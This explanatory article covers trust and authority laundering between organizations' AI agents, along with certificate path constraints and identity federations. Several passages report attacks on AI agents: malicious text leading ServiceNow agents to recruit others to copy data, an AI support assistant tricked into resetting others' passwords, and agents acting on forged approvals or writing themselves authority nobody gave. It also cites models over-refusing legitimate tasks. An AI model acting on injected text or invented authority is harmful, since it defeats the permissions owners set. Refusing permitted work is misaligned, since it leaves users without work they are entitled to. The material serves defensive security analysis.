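Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, in *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies*, give an example with two county offices. At the treasurer's office, a tax collection clerk has more permissions than a junior tax collection clerk. One link gives the junior clerk the permissions of a property tax clerk at the county clerk's office. Another gives the property tax clerk the permissions of a tax collection clerk at the treasurer's office. So the path is:

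junior collection clerk → property tax clerk → collection clerk.

Each link is safe on its own, but together they give the junior clerk the permissions of a more senior role. Two other links in the same example let a manager get around a rule that nobody may hold the tax assessment and tax billing roles at once.

Software can find such paths quickly. The number of steps in Gong and Qian's method grows at most with the cube of the number of users and roles. For 1,000 users and roles, that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can handle.

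Deciding which links to remove is much harder. Removing all of them is always safe but defeats the purpose. Software can add links one at a time and keep each one that passes the check, but the result depends on the order. Suppose link 1 conflicts with links 2 and 3, which don't conflict with each other. If the software tries link 1 first, it keeps only that link, when it could have kept both 2 and 3.

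Gong and Qian prove that finding the largest safe set is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 proposed links, but with 40 links there are about a trillion. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of links of the best one. Gong and Qian (1996) add in *Computational issues in secure interoperation* that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no program can always solve it. Shafiq and colleagues choose the links with integer programming, a standard optimization technique, and let organizations give up some autonomy in return for more sharing.

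If the links between organizations form a tree, with no loops, then the whole network is secure as long as every neighboring pair is secure. Alder, Birch and Cedar form a line, so checking each pair is enough. But suppose Cedar's agent may also correct product descriptions in Alder's catalogue. The three companies now form a ring. An Alder trainee who isn't allowed to edit the catalogue could ask Birch's agent for a change, and Birch's agent could ask Cedar's agent to make it. No pair of companies would find a problem by checking the links between them. Agents that choose partners in the middle of a job could create rings like this before anyone has reviewed them, and no single company has a list of all the links.

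These results don't cover Maya's spending limit well. The security principle protects access within one organization, but the $6,000 charge happens at Cedar. Administrators could forbid Alder's agent to use Birch's account, but Alder's agent uses the account through Birch, and Gong and Qian's main analysis applies such a ban only to direct access. They suggest extending the ban to indirect access, and their method for finding violations would still work.

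### Documented cases

The largest documented case involved stolen tokens, so it wasn't authority laundering in the strict sense. In August 2025, attackers stole data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They used tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other services, so one theft could lead to more. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to CyberScoop.

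Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes Salesloft's explanation that the attackers had access to its GitHub account, which held its source code, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had given Drift to connect to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google confirmed that on August 9 the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

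The attackers didn't have to trick Drift's agent because they could present its tokens themselves. Much like Cedar, Salesforce received valid credentials from a trusted intermediary, but those credentials didn't show whether the customer wanted the data exported. Narrow permissions limited part of the damage. Larsen and colleagues note that the email tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not for other accounts at the same company.

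An incident in 2026 comes closer to laundering. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that on May 31, instructions spread on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They had no permission to change those accounts, but the assistant did. The CyberSec Guru, a security site cited by The Decoder, calls this a textbook confused deputy attack. The incident involved only one company's agent, however. It was also a failure of authentication, since some attackers reportedly fooled an automated identity check.

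Researchers have also demonstrated the problem between agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security firm AppOmni had found a weakness in Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Now Assist's agents could find one another and ask for help, so malicious text could lead an agent with a harmless task to recruit others to copy sensitive data or change records. AppOmni's Aaron Costello described this as "expected behavior" under certain default settings rather than a bug in the AI.

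AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such agents, found that the attack could work even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on. It recommends separating agents with different duties and supervising them. A company can change those settings on its own platform, but Alder can't change how Birch's agent works with Cedar's.

### What controlled studies have found

Models may trust other agents more than they trust people. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a success rate of 41.2% for direct malicious prompts and 82.4% for attacks that exploited trust between agents. These percentages equal 7 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably the share of models that failed rather than the share of attempts that succeeded.

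In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forged approval leads to a real action. In their system, one agent collected information, another reviewed the request, and a third carried it out on a database of emails. The 60 test tasks included 24 that the agents weren't supposed to perform. In one attack, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals. The third agent then carried out the forbidden action in every trial without authorization checks and in none with them.

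The first result is unsurprising, because the fake reviewer approved everything and there was no other safeguard. The results were more informative when the researchers then gave the attacker the key for signing approvals. Checking only the signature stopped none of the forbidden actions, but a separate policy check, which looked up whether the action was allowed regardless of who had approved it, stopped all of them. Birch holds its own signing key, so Cedar would need a similar policy check that didn't depend on Birch.

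Safin and colleagues also put a forged approval in a document and left the real reviewer in place. The reviewer, a version of Google's Gemma 4 model, never approved a forbidden task, but the fake approval caused it to block 49% of the legitimate ones. When an extra model removed such claims before the review, that figure fell to 7%. The reviewer then approved 4.2% of the forbidden tasks, but the later checks stopped them.

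*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measured how well models recognize the limits of a requester's permission. Each simulated company lacked a permission check, so that the agent's own judgment was the main barrier to unauthorized actions. Most tasks came in two versions, one in which company records allowed the action and one in which they didn't. In one task, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000, so whether the payment is allowed depends on whether the notice has taken effect.

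Across 12 models, the agents avoided the prohibited action in 88.0% of the relevant runs and handled both versions correctly in 79.1% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra was more cautious than average, avoiding the prohibited action in 99.1% of runs, but it failed to complete 15.8% of the legitimate tasks.

The most relevant result for Cedar comes from a follow-up with six models, in which the researchers removed the evidence about permission. On 27 matched tasks, agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the evidence was missing, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that they had no permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 violations with missing evidence:

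| Task | Violations when records denied permission | Violations when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Total of transfers across borders | 2 of 18 | 26 of 36 |
| Count under a revised policy | 2 of 18 | 14 of 36 |
| Batches of safety records | 0 of 18 | 11 of 36 |
| Withdrawal of consent | 1 of 18 | 10 of 36 |
| The other 23 tasks | 12 of 414 | 39 of 828 |

On the other 23 tasks, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers picked out the four tasks after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Still, three of the four required a complete running total. Maya's spending limit also requires one, and Cedar can't see what Birch has already spent.

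An agent can also create false permission in its own notes. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), models wrote notes that other models later acted on. Every note-writing model recorded authority that nobody had given, in every field tested, including finance and cybersecurity. Qwen-Plus in finance was the clearest outlier, at 43.8%. Replacing the model that read the notes changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than one percentage point. If Birch's agent wrongly noted that Alder had approved express service, a better model reading the note later probably wouldn't correct it.

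### Defenses and what they miss

Reece's requirement R6, that both the agent and the user must be entitled to an action, addresses the basic form of laundering. However, Maya's general rights can be broader than her instructions. Suppose Alder lets her spend up to $10,000 on an order. Both tests would then allow the $6,000 charge. Cedar also has to apply the limit for this task:

min($50,000 for the agent, $10,000 for the user, $2,000 for the task) = $2,000.

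The rule can't work if Cedar doesn't know that Maya is involved. Trent (2026) warns in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that user identity usually disappears after two steps. This often happens because a gateway, the software that routes agents' requests, calls the next service under its own shared account. The service then gives every user the shared account's permissions. Trent recommends gateways that can enforce a rule such as "finance users, only through this agent, only for reading". If the information about the user is missing, ordinary software at Cedar should refuse the request rather than leave the decision to Cedar's language model.

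Companies can also tie credentials to a task. *SUDP* (2026) is a protocol that lets an agent trigger an operation the user has authorized without giving it reusable authority. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval, and carries out the operation itself. Attackers who broke into the agent would find no useful token to steal, but they could try to break into the custodian instead. SUDP also doesn't stop Birch's agent from using a different credential, such as the one for Birch's account.

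Separate client accounts would limit what one job can reach. Birch could open an account for Alder at Cedar with a limit of, say, $10,000, so that a mistake on Alder's order couldn't use other clients' money. But $6,000 is still below that limit. A separate account for each order could have the right limit, but it would take more administration, and Birch's agent would still choose which account to charge. Separate credentials can also be stolen together, as in the Drift theft. Customers had given Drift separate tokens for their own systems, but the attackers could collect many of them from one company's cloud environment.

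That leaves Birch's standing permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that tests check both what agents do and which unauthorized actions remain possible. By that standard, the $50,000 account is a problem even if nobody has misused it.

According to Reece, Birch could close this route by running its agent without standing credentials, or Cedar could close it by refusing those credentials for requests from agents. The second option requires Cedar to tell an agent's request from a person's, which is difficult if both use the same login.

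Birch may also need the account for its own shipments. Cedar could keep it open for those and require a client's grant for everything else, but then Birch's agent could label order 4471 as Birch's own goods. Customs paperwork normally names the importer, so Cedar's software could compare that name with the account holder's and hold the charge if they differ.

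## Certificates that limit what another organization can vouch for

If Cedar wants a grant from Alder before it charges Birch's account, it has to know which public key is Alder's. Anyone, including Birch, can create a key and attach Alder's name to it.

Organizations usually tie a public key to a name, such as freight-agent.birch.example, with a certificate, which is a signed record valid for a limited period. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate and is supposed to check that the applicant controls the name. The standard format, X.509, dates from 1988. Browsers use X.509 certificates to check websites' identities, and agents can present them through mutual TLS.

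A receiver starts with a few certificate authority (CA) keys that it accepts without further proof, called trust anchors. If none of those CAs signed the agent's certificate, the receiver needs a chain, called a certification path, in which one of them certifies a second CA's key, the second may certify a third's, and the last certifies the agent's. This is a form of transitive trust, but X.509 lets each CA limit what the next one can vouch for.

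*Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) explains that any certificate authority (CA) can issue a certificate for any name unless someone has constrained that CA. *RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet rules for X.509, describes a stricter 1993 scheme for secure email with a single hierarchy, in which a CA could certify only names below its own. Version 3 of X.509, finished in 1996, made it possible to replace that rule with optional constraints.

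### Cross-certification and bridges

Suppose Alder and Birch each run a CA for their own employees and agents. Alder's software trusts only Alder's CA, so it rejects certificates from Birch. Alder's CA can change this by signing a certificate, called a cross-certificate, for the public key of Birch's CA. Alder's software can then build a path from Alder's CA, through Birch's, to Birch's freight agent, without anyone installing a new trust anchor on every machine. The cross-certificate works in only one direction, so Birch's CA has to sign a second one if Birch wants to accept Alder's certificates too.

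Pairwise links become unmanageable in a large group. For 200 organizations to accept one another's certificates, they need

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 relationships,

or 39,800 cross-certificates if every link runs both ways. A bridge is a CA whose job is to cross-certify other CAs. With a bridge, each organization needs one relationship, so there are 200 relationships and 400 cross-certificates. Alder's software still starts from Alder's own CA, but the path to Birch now passes through the bridge.

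In return, Alder has to rely on the bridge's judgment of 199 organizations that it may never have dealt with.

### The US Federal Bridge

The US government's Federal Bridge lets agencies accept certificates that other organizations have issued, for example to contractors. A 2008 list, *Entities that are Cross-Certified with the Federal Bridge Certification Authority (FBCA)*, shows NASA, the Defense Department and the Treasury joining in September 2002. The program's notice *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration* names 11 CAs that were due to receive new cross-certificates in 2026:

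| Kind of member | Members |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | Defense Department, Patent and Trademark Office |
| Companies | DigiCert, Entrust, Exostar, IdenTrust, WidePoint, XTec |
| Other bridges | CertiPath, Southwest Texas Regional Advisory Council, Transglobal Secure Collaboration Program |

The bridges in the last row choose their own members. *Criteria and Methodologies* (Spencer, 2026) sets out CertiPath's rules for joining its bridge. A federal agency could therefore receive a certificate from a company that CertiPath approved but that the federal program may never have examined. The program reviews an applicant bridge's procedures for admitting and overseeing members, but this review does not examine each company.

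Members sign an agreement with the government and must be independently audited every year, according to *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*. The program also has a procedure for dealing with members that don't meet their obligations, and a written policy, now at version 3.9. It is a more formal arrangement than the lists of trusted companies that some agent proposals ask Cedar to keep.

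The bridge also needs a common measure of how carefully its members work. IdenTrust lists five levels of assurance in the bridge's policy: Rudimentary, Basic, Medium, Medium Hardware and High. The level reflects how firmly the certificate ties a key to a person, how well that person's private key is protected, and how secure the CA is. An agency can require certificates at Medium or above for a particular service. If freight companies had a similar bridge, Cedar could learn from it that someone had checked Birch's identity carefully, but not whether Birch follows its clients' instructions.

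### Checking a path

Cooper et al. define an algorithm for checking a certification path. The software begins with the trust anchor's name and public key, the current time and any limits that the receiver wants to impose. It then works through the certificates in order, starting with the one that the anchor signed:

1. Verify the signature with the public key from the previous step.
2. Check that the certificate is within its validity period, that no one has revoked it, and that its issuer is the CA from the previous step.
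3. Compare the names in the certificate with the limits collected so far.
4. Work out which certificate policies still apply.
5. If another certificate follows, confirm that this one belongs to a CA and that the path isn't already too long.
6. Add this CA's limits to the earlier ones, then use its name and public key to check the next certificate.

If any check fails, or a certificate has a critical extension that the software can't process, the software rejects the whole path.

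The name limits in step 6 combine in a simple way. Let P be the set of permitted names and E the set of excluded names. When the software reaches a CA certificate that permits Pᵢ and excludes Eᵢ, it updates them:

P ← P ∩ Pᵢ  
E ← E ∪ Eᵢ

Every later name must be in P and outside E. Each certificate's permitted names are intersected with P and its excluded names are added to E, so no CA can restore names that an earlier one withheld. If one certificate permits birch.example and the next permits only freight.birch.example, only the narrower range remains. If the next one permits only cedar.example instead, no names of that type remain.

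The length limit can't grow either. The software tracks how many more CA certificates the path may contain. If that number is 0, it rejects the next CA certificate. Otherwise, it subtracts 1, then switches to the CA's own limit if that is smaller.

### One path that passes and two that fail

Suppose Alder's CA puts three limits in its cross-certificate for Birch's CA. Birch's CA may certify domain names only at or under birch.example, may certify email addresses only at birch.example, and may not certify any further CAs. Birch's freight agent then connects to Alder to ask Maya about a delivery address.

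| Certificate | Permitted domain names afterwards | Further CAs allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet; Alder's CA is the trust anchor | All | No limit | Continue |
| Birch's CA, signed by Alder's | birch.example and names under it | 0 | Continue |
| freight-agent.birch.example, signed by Birch's CA | No change | No change | Accept |

Suppose a thief at Birch uses its CA to issue a certificate for purchasing-agent.alder.example. The signature is genuine and the dates are valid, but the name is outside the permitted range, so Alder's software must reject the certificate. Without the constraint, Alder's systems could mistake the thief's software for Maya's agent.

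Alder's software also rejects paths that are too long. Suppose Birch's CA certifies Cedar's CA, which then certifies customs-agent.cedar.example. The software stops at Cedar's CA because L is 0. With only name limits, Alder would still reject that certificate, but it would accept one that Cedar's CA issued for customs-agent.birch.example. Name limits restrict which names the certificates can contain, but only the length limit prevents Birch from letting another company vouch for those names.

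Alder needs the separate limit on email addresses because a constraint on one type of name leaves the other types unrestricted. If Alder had limited only domain names, Birch could have certified maya@alder.example. The programming language Go has a test for this rule, in which any domain name a CA certifies must be under example.com, and a certificate for the IP address 10.1.1.1 still passes.

The same text can also have different meanings for different types of name:

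| Type of name | What a constraint of "birch.example" permits |
|---|---|
| Domain name | birch.example and every name under it |
| Email address | Addresses at birch.example, but not at mail.birch.example |
| Web address or other URI | Only the host birch.example |

For email addresses and URIs, a leading dot makes the rule cover hosts under birch.example but not birch.example itself. An administrator who copies the same text into every field could easily allow too much or too little.

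The limits also have to be in the right certificate. Alder might skip cross-certification and install Birch's CA certificate as a trust anchor. Under Cooper et al., Alder's software may then ignore any name constraints in that certificate, because the validation algorithm takes only a name and a key from the anchor. Alder would have to set the limits in its own software instead.

### Mapping certificate policies

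A certificate can also identify the policy under which the CA issued it. For example, Alder's "verified" policy might require an employee to show identification in person, and Birch might have a similar policy called "standard". Alder's cross-certificate can contain a policy mapping that marks the two as equivalent. A policy applies to the whole path only if every certificate lists it or an equivalent.

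Mapping policies creates the same danger as translating permissions. If Birch's "standard" policy requires only a working email address, the mapping makes Alder's software treat an email check as an in-person one. With a bridge, there may be two mappings, one from Alder's policy to the bridge's and then one from the bridge's to Birch's.

X.509 provides three controls. The first stops further policy mapping, the second requires an acceptable policy to apply to the whole path, and the third stops CAs from using "any policy" as a wildcard. Each control specifies how many more certificates may appear before it takes effect. Later certificates can lower that number but can't raise it. If Alder sets the first control to 1 in its certificate for the bridge, the bridge can map its own policies to Birch's, but Birch can't map its policies to Cedar's.

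The original method for tracking policies kept a tree with a separate branch for every sequence of mappings. If every CA certificate contains two policies and maps each of them to both, the number of branches doubles at each step, reaching 2²⁰, or about a million, after 20 steps. An attacker could exhaust a server's memory by sending it a small set of these certificates. *Updates to X.509 Policy Validation* (Benjamin, 2024) corrects this flaw by merging the duplicates, so the same 20 steps need only about 40 entries and produce the same applicable policies.

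Benjamin also recommends that CAs stop issuing policy mappings, so that software can turn the feature off. That would be hard for the Federal Bridge, which maps the policies of every CA it cross-certifies to its own.

### DigiNotar and other authorities without limits

Browsers trusted DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to certify any website. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered every site directly under google.com. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from hundreds of thousands of internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

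The false certificates had genuine signatures and valid dates, so they passed browsers' path validation. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for names ending in .nl, they would have rejected the Google certificate but still accepted false certificates for Dutch sites. No higher authority could revoke DigiNotar's root certificates, so browser makers had to remove them in software updates, and the company went bankrupt that September.

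A CA can also create an unlimited authority by delegating. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes how the security company Symantec gave UniCredit, a bank, a CA certificate with no constraints. UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke industry rules, and it lacked the required audits. Symantec eventually told it to stop, but UniCredit issued another certificate in October 2016, and Symantec revoked UniCredit's CA certificate. Name constraints would have limited the harm UniCredit could do to anyone else, although they wouldn't have fixed the badly formed certificates.

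### The path that nobody intended

Symantec was also responsible for the clearest example of unwanted transitive trust. It took part in the Federal Bridge and also ran CAs that browsers trusted. From 2009 to July 2016, it regularly had a valid cross-certificate that connected the two:

browser → Symantec → Federal Bridge → the bridge's other members.

As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the federal network valid in browsers. Mozilla had not accepted the network's own application to join its list of trusted CAs, and some CAs in the network were unaudited. People browsing the web therefore depended on organizations Mozilla had never approved, and had no practical way of knowing it. Symantec apparently didn't realize until around February 2016 that browsers would accept these certificates.

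Symantec blamed browsers for not processing the policy extensions that the federal network relied on. This was partly fair, since a policy limit can't block a certificate path in software that ignores policies. But the standard doesn't require all software to support policy mapping, so Symantec should not have depended on it. IdenTrust, which had created similar links, revoked its cross-certificate within weeks of hearing about the problem, whereas Symantec let its own expire.

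The risk remains. The 2026 migration notice advises federal agencies to add certain cross-certificates to their lists of untrusted CAs to prevent "unintended path building".

### Software that misses constraints or valid paths

Name constraints protect Alder only if its software enforces them. According to research cited in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019), Firefox was at one time the only major browser that enforced them.

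Netflix's developers wanted an internal CA that nobody could use to impersonate outside websites, so they built BetterTLS, a set of tests for software that checks certificates. They found that some programs took a site's name from an older certificate field, the "common name", without checking it against the constraints, so a restricted CA could put a forbidden name there. Other programs accepted a certificate with one excluded name as long as it also had an acceptable one, although the standard requires every name to pass.

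| Software | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| curl 7.68.0, in December 2021 | Limits on numerical addresses | An address in the common name got around the limit |
| A curl release from January 2020 | Finding a valid path | 20 tests passed; 61 skipped because it couldn't handle branching paths |
| Go's standard library, in recent tests | Both name constraints and finding a path | All passed |

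The last result comes from a change to Go's *crypto/tls* that added the BetterTLS tests to the library's test suite. The result shows that careful developers can implement the rules correctly, but Alder would still need to test the software its agents use.

The validation algorithm also assumes that the software already has a path to check. Cross-certificates can create several paths to the same agent, some of them expired or blocked by constraints. According to a note in Go's tests, OpenSSL, a widely used security library, doesn't consider name constraints while it builds a path. So it might choose a blocked path and reject a certificate that would be valid through another path.

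That error is safe, but it interrupts legitimate work. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, had a CA that held certificates issued by two roots. Older software trusted only the first root, which expired on September 30, 2021, and newer software accepted only the second. Websites could in theory have sent both certificates, but many programs couldn't choose between them.

Replacing a bridge's key raises the same problem for a whole network. The Federal Bridge planned to move from a 2,048-bit key to a 4,096-bit one between August 27 and November 30, 2026. The plan kept both the old and new paths valid for several weeks, so agencies had time to install the new certificates before the bridge revoked the old ones. If Alder and Cedar connected through a freight bridge, their agents might stop recognizing each other after a change like this, even though neither company had changed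 anything.

### Names do not include spending limits

Name constraints could fix one weakness in hop-by-hop trust. Cedar could apply the same rule to tokens and accept statements about alder.example only if they are signed with a key certified for alder.example. Birch could then no longer invent an Alder employee or vouch by itself that Maya had approved something.

Name constraints wouldn't enforce Maya's $2,000 limit, though, because a path of certificates establishes only who holds a key.

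Certificates are better suited to establishing which key is Alder's than to carrying a spending limit, which can go in a grant signed with that key. A company could define a certificate extension for spending limits and mark it critical, but existing software would reject the unfamiliar extension. Birch would also need a new certificate for each job, when one certificate for an agent might otherwise cover hundreds of orders.

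### SPIFFE federation

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, makes the limit on names automatic. Birch's freight agent might have the ID spiffe://birch.example/freight-agent, where birch.example is the trust domain. Birch issues the agent a certificate, usually short-lived, that contains this ID. Birch also publishes a "trust bundle", which contains the public keys for checking its certificates.

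To federate with Birch, Cedar's administrator records Birch's trust domain, the web address of its bundle and a way to authenticate that address. Cedar's software can then fetch new keys whenever Birch changes them. When an agent presents a certificate, the software:

1. reads the trust domain from the agent's ID;
2. finds the bundle that Cedar has stored for that domain;
3. checks the certificate with the keys in that bundle and no others.

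If Birch signs a certificate for spiffe://alder.example/purchasing-agent, Cedar looks for Alder's keys to verify it, not Birch's, so it rejects the certificate whether or not it has a bundle for Alder. Birch's CA doesn't need a name constraint, because Cedar's lookup limits each company's keys to that company's names. This has the same effect as the 1993 rule but doesn't need a worldwide hierarchy.

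Federation also stops after one step. If Alder federates with Birch and Birch with Cedar, Cedar still has no keys for Alder and must add them separately. That rules out accidental paths like Symantec's, but each pair of organizations again needs its own relationship, which means up to 19,900 relationships among 200 organizations. Automatic key updates make each relationship easier to maintain, but not to set up. SPIFFE has no central register of trust domains, so someone at Cedar has to confirm that alder.example belongs to the real manufacturer. OpenID Federation reduces that work by letting intermediaries introduce organizations to one another, with limits on names and path length much like those in X.509.

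## Identity federations in research and business

Universities have relied on introductions of this kind for 15 years. A researcher can log in to a foreign university's archive with an account from their home university, even if the two universities have never dealt with each other. If freight companies copied the arrangement, Cedar might be able to recognize Alder without a separate agreement.

### How a researcher logs in to another university's service

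Suppose Ana works at a university in North Macedonia and needs data from an archive at a Finnish university.

1. She opens the archive's website and picks her own university from a list.
2. The archive sends her browser to her university's login page.
3. She logs in there, so the archive never sees her password.
4. Her university signs an assertion, a short-lived statement that it has just authenticated her, and her browser carries it to the archive. The assertion can include attributes, such as her name or the fact that she is on the staff.
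5. The archive checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time.
6. The archive decides what she may do.

Most of these logins use SAML, an older standard for signed login statements. Ana's university is the identity provider, and the archive is the service provider.

For step 5, the archive needs the university's public key. It gets the key from federation metadata, a signed file that lists members with their keys and web addresses. Ana's university registers with AAIEduMk, North Macedonia's national federation. AAIEduMk sends its list to eduGAIN, which the European research networking organization GÉANT runs. eduGAIN combines the national lists and passes them to other federations, including Finland's Haka, where the archive is registered. eduGAIN takes no part in the login.

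*Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026) reports that eduGAIN connected 83 federations, with 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services, at the end of 2025. AAIEduMk accounted for 4 of the identity providers and 52 of the services. GÉANT's 2026 anniversary article, *eduGAIN*, gives the number of federations as 84. Separate arrangements between every identity provider and every service would number about 24 million.

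Step 6 remains the archive's decision. Ana's university can confirm that she is a researcher, but it can't give her access to someone else's data. eduroam, the universities' shared Wi-Fi service, divides the work the same way. The home institution authenticates the visitor, and the host decides whether to grant network access. Kremers and colleagues report 1.55 billion successful international eduroam logins in 2025, so this division works on a large scale.

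### Rules for identity, attributes and security incidents

The signature shows the archive which university is vouching for Ana, but not how the university checked who she is or whether anyone there would respond if a thief used her account. REFEDS, a group that represents research federations, sets common rules for both.

Its assurance framework has low, medium and high levels for how carefully an organization checked a person's identity. The university states the level for each user, because a professor may have shown a passport while a visiting student gave only an email address. The archive can then refuse anyone below medium. Universities generally assess themselves, though, and at the end of 2025 eduGAIN had not yet implemented its plan to require baseline assurance from every member. Some services add their own checks, such as the login system for Europe's public supercomputers, which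 validates users' passports and requires a second login factor.

Another problem is that universities often withhold attributes, which Kremers and colleagues call one of the biggest barriers for services. A university has good reason to be careful with staff data, but it can't review thousands of services one by one. REFEDS therefore defines categories of service. A service in the Research and Scholarship category supports research collaboration and needs only a few attributes, such as a name and email address. Its national federation checks that the service qualifies and tags its metadata. A university can then release those attributes to every tagged service. Newer categories cover anonymous and pseudonymous access, for services that don't need a user's name.

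Under Sirtfi, the security incident framework, members agree to install security updates promptly, keep logs that can help trace a user's actions, publish a security contact, and help other members investigate incidents. They assess their own compliance, and their federation records the claim in the metadata.

| Rule | Identity providers | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Research and Scholarship | 2,125 (34%) support it | 463 (12%) have the tag |
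| Sirtfi | 1,418 (23%) | 2,026 (52%) |
| Code of Conduct on data protection | 882 (14%) | 312 (8%) |

The 12% isn't necessarily a failure, since many services, such as journal publishers, don't qualify as research collaborations. The Sirtfi figures are more worrying, because an archive that required Sirtfi would turn away more than three-quarters of identity providers. It could lose a smaller share of its users if large universities are more likely to comply.

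eduGAIN's security team does test one part of these commitments. It emails each federation's security contact a link to a simple math problem, which shows whether a person reads the mailbox. In one earlier round, only 36 of 61 federations responded within the seven days allowed, according to GÉANT. By the end of 2025, 81 of 83 met the requirement for a security contact. Among individual universities and services, however, only 45% had a security contact in the metadata.

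A national federation can take away a member's tag or drop the member from its metadata. Old copies of the metadata expire fairly soon. For example, the file that AAIEduMk supplied on October 30, 2025, was valid for eight days, according to eduGAIN. But eduGAIN was still developing a filter for members that don't meet its baseline requirements, so failing to meet them didn't automatically lead to removal. eduGAIN can also expel a whole federation, as it did with two Russian ones in January 2023. Its *Membership news from last 18 months* attributes the decision to a request from the executive committee but gives no reason, so the expulsions aren't evidence that anyone enforces Sirtfi this way. Expelling a federation cuts off all its universities, including those that followed the rules.

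### OpenID Federation

eduGAIN's members normally download a large file that covers everyone. With OpenID Federation, a receiver can instead collect signed statements about the one organization it wants to check. *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 is Complete* (2026) traces the standard to a 2016 conference, where a colleague challenged the identity specialist Roland Hedberg to bring eduGAIN to OpenID Connect.

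Suppose freight companies set up a federation called Portline, which Alder and Birch join through a trade association. Cedar already has Portline's public key and accepts Portline as a trust anchor. To check Alder's authorization server, Cedar builds what the standard calls a trust chain:

1. Cedar downloads the server's signed description of itself, which contains its public keys and names the association as its superior.
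2. Cedar downloads the association's description of itself, which names Portline.
3. Cedar gets a signed statement about Alder's server from the association, and one about the association from Portline. Each contains the public keys of the member it describes.
4. Cedar verifies Portline's statement with Portline's key. That gives it the association's keys, which it uses to verify the statement about Alder's server. It then uses the keys in that statement to check the server's description of itself.
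5. Cedar applies any limits and policies in the statements.

This would solve the problem that SPIFFE leaves to an administrator, because Cedar could get Alder's key without contacting anyone at Alder. Cedar would still depend on the association having checked that this server belongs to the real manufacturer. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses "trust" mainly to mean that two parties belong to the same federation. Whether a member is competent or honest is largely outside the standard's scope.

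#### How policies combine

Portline and the association can both restrict their members' metadata, which includes the scopes that a client may request. One type of rule, "subset_of", keeps only the values on a list. If two superiors both use it, the receiver takes the intersection of their lists. Here is how that might work for Birch's agent, with invented scopes:

| Step | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Portline's "subset_of" list | freight.book, customs.estimate, customs.file |
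| The association's "subset_of" list | customs.estimate, customs.file, warehouse.release |
| Intersection of the two lists | customs.estimate, customs.file |
| Scopes in the agent's own metadata | freight.book, customs.file |
| Scopes that remain | customs.file |

The association's list includes "warehouse.release", but that has no effect because Portline's list doesn't. As with X.509 name limits, the association can only tighten the policy. If the two lists had nothing in common, Birch's agent would have no scopes, but the chain would still be valid. But if Portline required every client to have "customs.estimate" and the association left it off its list, the policies would conflict, and Cedar would have to reject the whole chain. One careless edit by the association could therefore cut off all the clients it covers.

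Like certificates, these policies are a poor place for Maya's $2,000 limit, because they apply to everything Birch's agent does until someone changes them. If Portline did add its own spending rule, it would have to choose the right field. Software must reject the chain if it doesn't recognize a policy rule marked as critical, but must ignore any unfamiliar entry in the separate field for constraints, such as limits on names and path length.

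#### What a trust mark proves

A trust mark is a signed statement that a member meets a particular set of requirements. Hedberg and colleagues use Sirtfi as an example, with the Swedish federation SWAMID as the issuer. The owner of a mark can authorize someone else to issue it. They compare this to vehicle inspections, where a government sets the rules and private garages do the inspecting.

Before Cedar relies on a mark, it should build a trust chain to the issuer and confirm that Portline accepts that issuer for this type of mark. It then checks the signature, the member's name and any expiry date. A valid mark proves that an accepted issuer vouched for the member, but the member may no longer comply. Some marks prove less, because anyone may issue a type of mark that Portline lists without naming issuers, and a federation can let members sign their own. Marks don't have to expire, so Cedar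 may need to ask the issuer whether an old one is still valid.

#### Current status and use for agents

OpenID Federation 1.0 became final in February 2026. The OpenID Foundation reports that developers tested nine implementations from nine countries together in Amsterdam that month. Version 1.1 followed in May. It adds no functions but separates the general rules from those specific to OpenID Connect, which makes the general rules easier to use with other protocols. eduGAIN began a pilot in July 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of its members had joined, and six had registered trust anchors.

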